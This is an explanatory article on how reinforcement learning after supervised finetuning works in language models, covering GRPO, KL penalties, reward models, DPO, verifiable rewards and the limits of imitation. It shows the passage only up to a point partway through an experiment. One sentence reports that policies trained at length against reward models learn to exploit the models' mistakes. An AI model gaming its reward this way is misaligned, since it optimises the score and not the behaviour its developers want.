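# Reinforcement learning after supervised finetuning: how it exceeds its training examples, instils refusal, and what it costs

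## What happens in the reinforcement learning stage, and what comes before it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of AI assistants apply it late in training, to a language model that can already write fluent text and answer questions. The model first learns to predict large amounts of text in pretraining, then learns to reproduce example answers in supervised finetuning (SFT). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls everything after pretraining "post-training" and says its purpose is to make the model safer and more usable.

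### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web.

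The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same family of models, responds to the same words with two sentences that identify Bush as the president and give the dates of his terms.

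SFT supplies the habit of answering. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an example answer, and go on training with the same next-token method on this much smaller dataset. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its example answer, $y_t$ the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the log-probability of the example answer.

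This formula doesn't measure whether the example answer is good. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the formula treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same sort of error, and that it raises the probability of every demonstration, including the poor ones. "Dataset quality" in SFT means how good the example answers are, not how many there are.

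SFT trains the model to imitate a careless example as strongly as a careful one. Stiennon and colleagues trained on Reddit posts and their writers' own summaries. One young man asks for advice about his first date ever, but his summary calls it a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which leaves out that he has never been on one. When Stiennon and colleagues had people rate the human-written summaries on a seven-point scale, only 23% got full marks.

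Supervised finetuning datasets have changed greatly in size and origin. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by hired contractors, for the supervised stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Two years later, Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them generated by other language models.

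### One step of reinforcement learning

The RL stage usually starts from the SFT model. It needs prompts but no example answers, because the model writes the answers itself. One step runs as follows:

1. The model samples several answers to each prompt in a batch. Because sampling is random, the answers differ.
2. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward.
3. The training program turns each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse the answer did than expected.
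4. An update to the parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The updated model then answers the next batch of questions. Learning from the model's own current answers is called "on-policy" learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the company's first run lasted 10,400 updates.

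Algorithms differ mainly in how they decide what reward to expect. DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big(r_j-\bar r\big)^2}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The numerator is the reward minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, and the denominator $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread.

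Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem 16 times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to +3.9. A rare success thus gets a harder push than a common one. If all 16 succeed, or all fail, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to learning. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and *AgentMath* (2025), which applies GRPO to models that use tools, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by it.)

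The update then raises the following sum:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big), \qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the answer's probability under the model being updated with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy that sampled it. DeepSeek needs the ratio because it samples 8,192 answers at a time and uses them over 16 updates, so by the later updates the model differs slightly from the copy that produced the answers. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clipping. Once a good answer is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was at sampling, clipping stops any further increase in its probability from raising the formula's value.

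In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each reasoning step separately, which requires a second model that can judge steps. Most earlier systems, including InstructGPT, used PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO has the same clipping but estimates the expected reward with an additional network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

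When an answer the model produces has a negative advantage, RL makes that answer less likely. SFT has no equivalent, because it can only make the given answers more likely. This is one of several reasons why scoring a model's answers can help it exceed its training examples.

### The objective and its leash

Thousands of such updates can carry a model a long way from where it began. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

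$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average of $r(x,y)$ over prompts $x$ from the dataset and answers $y$ that the policy samples. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. For an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the SFT model, the penalty is $\beta \log 10 \approx 2.3\beta$.

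Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from producing only one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model (the network that scores answers) was trained on.

The objective also has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a new method:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

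$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the RL stage would ideally produce the SFT model with its answers reweighted by reward. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by $\beta$, that one ends up $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the other. An answer the SFT model almost never gives becomes common only if its reward is much higher than that of other answers or $\beta$ is very small. Real training only approximates this solution.

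In practice, the penalty has become weaker. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far. *AgentMath* drops the penalty altogether to encourage exploration, and so does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), another study of mathematical reasoning with tools. In both, a fixed rule checks the answers. The rule works equally well however far the policy has moved, which removes one of the two original reasons for the penalty.

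### Where the reward comes from

For most requests to an assistant, no formula separates good answers from bad ones, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects these comparisons and trains a reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score millions of answers without further human input.

The link between a comparison and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

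$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_1)\big)}{\exp\big(r(x,y_1)\big)+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $r$ is the score the reward model gives. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead for $y_1$ raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in rating predicts who will win. The formula implies that people almost never err when the gap in scores is large, but real people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, so the paper assumes that one human judgement in ten is random.

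To build the reward model for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed its last layer and made it output a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Training lowered $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the Bradley-Terry probability that $y_w$ is preferred.

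About 40 contractors supplied the data for InstructGPT. The data was noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test with separate groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. The reward in RLHF is therefore an estimate of what a particular group of people would prefer.

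Direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method, rearranges the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and trains the policy on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. It needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training, so it is simpler than RL and takes less compute, but it is limited to a fixed dataset.

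A language model can also compare the answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles. They showed a model a prompt, two answers and one of the principles, and asked it in a multiple-choice question which answer was better by that principle. The choices became the training data for a reward model, and the rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, used AI judgements only for harmlessness and kept human ones for helpfulness. DeepSeek later had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, compare answers for helpfulness too. The company asked for each verdict four times, shuffled the order of the answers to cancel any bias towards the one shown first, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

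Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, the system ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated tags, but the rewards did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these tasks because it had found that, in long runs, the policy learns to exploit their mistakes.

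One training run can mix these sources. In the last RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the automatic check scored answers to mathematics, code and logic problems, and a reward model scored responses to general requests for helpfulness or safety. A further term rewarded the share of words in the right language, because the model had tended to switch between English and Chinese while reasoning.

### From three steps to many rounds

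RLHF began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips a second or two long and asked which was better. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. InstructGPT extended it to many kinds of instructions in 2022 and established the sequence that textbooks still teach: SFT, then a reward model, then RL. ChatGPT followed the same year with nearly the same methods.

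The next change came in 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer and get much of their training through RLVR. The reasoning RL for *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, took 147,000 processor hours by Lambert's account, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. Lambert expects post-training's share of computing to keep growing.

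Calling RL the "final stage" is a simplification. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by running RL directly on the base model, with no SFT. For R1, it finetuned the base model on a few thousand examples, then ran RL on reasoning problems. It sampled many answers from the resulting model, used the good ones in a second round of SFT, and finished with another RL stage. The last two of InstructGPT's three steps, training a reward model and running RL, could also be repeated with new comparisons of the latest model's answers.

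Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judged in June that recipes had since changed more in the past year than in the three years before. According to the accompanying discussion, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, DPO has largely gone from the leading recipes, and several developers now train a set of specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, for fields such as mathematics or programming. They then merge the specialists into one general model, which samples its own answers while training moves its token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, combines more than ten specialists this way, and NVIDIA did the merging twice for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Other developers still train in sequence. GLM-5 has one supervised stage and then three RL stages, for reasoning, for work as an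 agent and for general use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish less, though Lambert describes their models too as products of many rounds of training.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) can use examples generated by a model already trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which blurs the line between the two kinds of training. The second round of SFT in *DeepSeek-R1* used around 800,000 examples. About three quarters were reasoning problems, with solutions drawn from a model that RL had already improved. A supervised dataset from 2026 may therefore owe much of its quality to earlier RL.

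## How good can a model become by imitation alone?

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as its demonstrators do. If they get a sum wrong one time in ten, a model that imitates them perfectly will too. Most of the human-written summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study scored below the maximum, and a model that copied their writers perfectly would do no better.

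A model trained on several demonstrators learns the mixture of their answers. Suppose three people each answer a third of the questions and are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. A perfect imitator is right 60% of the time, which is worse than the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the imitator's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, so it can't exceed that of the best demonstrator. The proof assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to answer any question, and that the model samples its answers with the exact probabilities it learned. If either assumption is dropped, an imitator can outperform the best demonstrator.

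### Errors that lead to more errors

Real imitators also make mistakes of their own. During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but when it writes an answer itself, it predicts from its own. After one mistake, it is continuing a text unlike those it trained on, so it may be more likely to make another. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

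Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get when a system learns any sequence of actions from demonstrations. Their test cases were a racing game and Mario Bros. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitator's error rate at each step while it follows the expert's path. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps (at most 1 per step), $\hat\pi$ is the imitator and $\pi^*$ the expert. If errors did not breed further errors, the extra term would be about $T\epsilon$.

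*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the quadratic growth can happen, giving a formula for a sequence-prediction task in which each prediction uses the previous item. By that formula, a model with an error rate of 1% over 100 steps makes about 29 mistakes on average when it runs on its own output, compared with one when it always sees the correct previous item. In the paper's remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and those answers are added to the training data. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the number of extra mistakes then grows only in proportion to length.

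In a popular argument, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applies this to text. A model with a 1% chance of error per token, he argues, gets a 100-token answer right only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument, which assumes that later tokens never undo an error. But a model can correct itself in the next sentence, and most tokens are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gathers evidence that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. If only nine of the 100 tokens could go wrong, each at the same 1% rate, the answer would be right 91% of the time.

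Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, have a more rigorous objection. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is total reward instead of cost, $R$ is its maximum, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length $T$ no longer appears. The proof compares whole answers. The chance that the imitator and the expert differ somewhere in an answer is the same whichever of them is writing, so running the imitator on its own output adds no further error. This result requires the log-probability loss that SFT uses, the same parameters at every step (as in today's language models), and a model that can represent the expert.

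That last condition mattered in Foster and colleagues' experiments. Performance did not fall significantly with length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. But when a transformer had to close open brackets in the right order, its errors increased with length because longer sequences required a more complex expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can grow with length when the model cannot represent its target, and that no training loss that adds up over tokens avoids this. A small model trained on a large model's answers may be unable to represent its target.

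In practice, a language model's earlier mistakes do make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the model was given one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The more errors the researchers then planted in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant.

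Models that reason before answering were not affected. They get much of their training through RL, but they also write much more before each answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the RL or the extra writing helps. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison from outside language, using a model that generates streams of trading messages. Over 500 messages, the gap between generated and real streams grew to 3.1 times its initial size. More training on real messages did not slow the growth, but training with a critic that scored whole sequences reduced the accumulated gap by 26%.

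### Beating every demonstrator

A setting called temperature lets a program sample from a model with probabilities other than those the model learned. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Low temperatures favour the most likely option, and at zero the program always picks it.

Suppose the right answer has probability 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the model is right $0.4^2/(0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2) \approx 73\%$ of the time. If everyone who errs makes the same mistake, that one wrong answer has probability 0.6, and the model is right only $0.4^2/(0.4^2 + 0.6^2) \approx 31\%$ of the time.

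| Temperature | Right, if six wrong answers have 0.1 each | Right, if one wrong answer has 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Low temperature works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. It removes scattered errors and entrenches shared ones. (In a language model it acts on each token, so for long answers it only approximates a vote between whole answers.)

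Zhang and colleagues showed the effect in chess by training transformers to predict the next character in records of human games, without the players' ratings as input. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a level of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where a blunder would have seriously hurt the player's chances.

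The third model did not surpass its players. The researchers attribute this to a difference between rating levels: a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions, so there was less variation to remove. Zhang and colleagues add that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

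Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tried the same thing with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each correct about a random 20% of the facts, and finetuned the small language model GPT-2 on what these experts wrote. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

The simulated experts erred independently, but real people often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform the people it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Lawyers answer more legal questions than other people do, so the data on law contains more of their answers and fewer popular errors. A model might also combine two facts when no single demonstrator knew both, such as who wrote a book and where that writer was born.

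### Training on the best of many answers

Developers can also improve the examples by sampling several answers to each prompt from the model, scoring them, and finetuning the model on the best. If the model gives a good answer with probability $p$, then $n$ samples include at least one good answer with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 10%, ten samples include a good answer 65% of the time, and 44 samples do so 99% of the time. When $p$ is 1%, ten samples include one only 10% of the time.

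This selection is called best-of-n sampling. It needs a judge that can recognise the good answer, which is often easier than writing one. It also takes a lot of computation if the model must produce ten answers for every one a user sees. Finetuning on the selected answers avoids that extra computation by teaching the model to give such an answer at the first attempt. DeepSeek built most of the second supervised dataset for *DeepSeek-R1* this way.

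Suppose the filter keeps all correct answers and nothing else. A model that imitates the filtered data perfectly has the original model's distribution, restricted to correct answers. On a prompt with a 10% success rate, every correct answer becomes ten times as likely. The exact solution of the RL objective approaches the same distribution when the reward is 1 or 0 and the KL penalty $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

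Qin and Springenberg (2025) developed this connection in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that SFT on curated data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the steps. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy that produced the answers, and $r$ a reward of 1 or 0. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,r(y)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

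The equality rewrites an average over the new model's answers as a weighted average over the old model's answers. It assumes that the old model can give every answer the new one can. The inequality holds because $u \ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$. On the right-hand side, only $r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the parameters. Its average over the answers with reward 1 is the SFT objective.

The bound is exact when the two policies agree and loosens as they diverge. When the model has made a correct answer ten times as likely, that answer contributes a factor of 10 to the true objective but only $1+\log 10 \approx 3.3$ to the bound. Qin and Springenberg therefore weight each example by the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), they keep this ratio between 0.2 and 1.8. Their method scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics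 competition, and they call it competitive with more advanced RL algorithms.

So the boundary between the two stages is partly a matter of convention, but they still differ. Wrong answers have reward 0 and drop out of the bound, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Ordinary SFT also gives every kept example the same weight, however often the model already solves the question. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) corrects this by subtracting the model's current success rate from the weight, so an example has weight 0.9 if the model solves the question 10% of the time and 0.1 if it solves it 90% of the time.

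In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identify another problem with the reward that SFT implicitly uses. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the lower a token's probability, the more this division magnifies the push towards it. They correct this by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, which cancels the division.

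### Imitating facts the model doesn't know

Some of those unlikely tokens belong to facts that the model never learned. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), expanding on a talk that year by John Schulman of OpenAI, argued that imitating these tokens teaches a model to make things up.

The argument concerns questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, not from text in the prompt. Suppose the training data includes such a question with a correct answer. If the model has the knowledge, SFT strengthens the useful habit of retrieving and stating it. If it doesn't, SFT still trains it to give that answer. The model may simply memorise the pair, which does little harm. But if it generalises, it learns to answer confidently whether or not it has the knowledge. Developers can't easily remove the examples that teach this, because they don't know exactly what knowledge a model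 has.

RL scores the model's own answers, and invented answers are usually wrong and lose reward. Goldberg suggests a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for errors. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for instance, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The model must sometimes say "I don't know" before RL can reinforce it, so Goldberg proposes teaching the phrase first through SFT, though the model may overuse it.

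The same argument applies to distillation, where one model learns from another's answers. Because the student and teacher know different facts, the student may learn to make up answers to questions that only the teacher could answer, and to decline questions that it could have answered.

Goldberg says this argument "provably holds", but he gives no experiment, and the argument assumes that developers don't know what the model knows. They can partly find out by asking the model each question several times and checking its answers. They can then write "I don't know" as the example answer to the questions it fails. This is still SFT, but the examples now depend on how the model's own answers were graded, much as in RL.

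### A thousand good examples

If SFT is a poor way to teach facts, it may need few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. To test this, they finetuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no RL. They took 750 of the examples from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves.

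People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and preferred GPT-4's the other 57%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, they rated LIMA's answer as good or better 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model finetuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset, Alpaca. This last comparison is the most informative because the base model was the same. GPT-4 and DaVinci003 started from different base models, so the study doesn't show how much RL would have added to LIMA.

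Further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model examined the effects of data quality and quantity separately. With 2,000 examples in both cases, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also helped, while adding more examples of the same sort did little. Adding just 30 handwritten dialogues to the training data greatly improved LIMA's conversations.

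*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the lesson about curation, explaining that a small, varied set is less likely to bias the model towards narrow or unbalanced examples. Developers have nevertheless used far larger datasets since, as for Tülu 3 and *DeepSeek-R1*, though these also serve a different purpose. LIMA's prompts asked for things like travel plans and alternate history, where a capable base model mostly needs to learn how to present what it knows. Most of DeepSeek's examples, by contrast, were reasoning problems with worked solutions.

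## Why can scoring answers lift a model above the answers it was shown?

People can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves. Someone who could not have written either of two poems may still know which is better, so developers can learn from people's comparisons what their writing would not show. Meta's researchers gave this explanation in *Llama 2* (2023), their paper on the company's second family of open models.

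*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* reports that many of the researchers at first preferred SFT. They collected 27,540 example answers, then compared 180 of them with samples from the finetuned model and found that the model's answers were often as good. They shifted their effort to collecting human comparisons of two answers and gathered more than a million. By their account, even skilled annotators write unevenly, and SFT teaches the model the whole range, including the worst answers. Annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers, so the reward model soon learns to give poor answers low scores. The model being trained also sometimes writes an answer that no annotator would have thought of, and annotators can still tell that it is better.

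Meta's researchers did not measure whether people compare answers more consistently than they write them. Their data does show that comparisons are most dependable when the answers differ a lot. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta still used people's writing for the next generation of models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where annotators also edited the answer they preferred to improve it further.

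Zhang and colleagues' chess models outplayed everyone in their training data, so *Llama 2* is too strict when it adds that the best annotators' writing limits what SFT can achieve. Scoring has a limit too, because a model cannot improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad (*Proof-Carrying Cognition*, 2026).

### How rewards change the probabilities

The exact solution of the RL objective shows how much a good judge can achieve. It takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

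$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the new probability of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the old one, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to one. Let $Z$ be their sum, and divide each by $Z$ to get a proper distribution, $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The whole expression then becomes

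$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which makes each new probability proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a model gives a good answer 10% of the time, a middling one 60% and a bad one 30%. The rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

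| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Factor $e^{r/\beta}$ | Old probability × factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.10 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.54 |
| Middling | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.43 |
| Bad | 0.30 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.041 | 0.03 |

The mean reward rises from −0.2 to 0.51, whereas a model that perfectly imitated the old answers would have stayed at −0.2. Nobody had to write a better answer, because the model already produced one occasionally.

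The new policy does not give the good answer every time because of the penalty. Always giving it would earn a mean reward of 1, but the KL divergence would be $\log 10\approx 2.3$ and the penalty 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The policy in the table scores 0.16 after its penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the new policy would give the good answer more than 99.9% of the time.

Multiplication also limits what training can do, because an answer with probability zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny one has much the same effect. If the example included another good answer with a probability of one in a billion, training would raise it to about five in a billion. But in practice the model would never sample that answer, so the answer would never receive a reward. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) interprets earlier experiments as showing that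 RL stays within what the base model can already sample. However, the formula treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so practice on one problem may make a good answer to another more likely.

### A puzzle about information

In RLHF, the rewards come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found it odd that this works so well. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that no calculation on a dataset can add information about where the data came from. A reward model is the result of such a calculation, so it can only lose information about what people prefer. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, because the same reward model scores them. Training the policy directly on the comparisons,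 as DPO does, would therefore seem better.

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model to comparisons between answers and then running RL on it produces the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons in one step. Any policy can serve as a reward model if the log-probability it gives an answer counts as that answer's reward. They assumed that the available policies, used this way, can express exactly the same reward functions as the available reward models.

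For example, if people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, the best-fitting reward model scores A higher than B by $\log 3\approx 1.1$. RL converts this difference back into probabilities, making A three times as likely as B. Direct training produces the same ratio by fitting a policy whose log-probabilities for A and B differ by $\log 3$.

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. A second theorem restores the penalty and shows that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, provided the network can represent the ideal policy. Neither result depends on the number of comparisons.

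### The reward model helps anyway

To test this equivalence in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. For the offline version, they ran DPO on human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO again with the top summary as the preferred answer and the bottom one as the rejected answer. They kept the optimiser and its settings the same, so only the training pairs differed.

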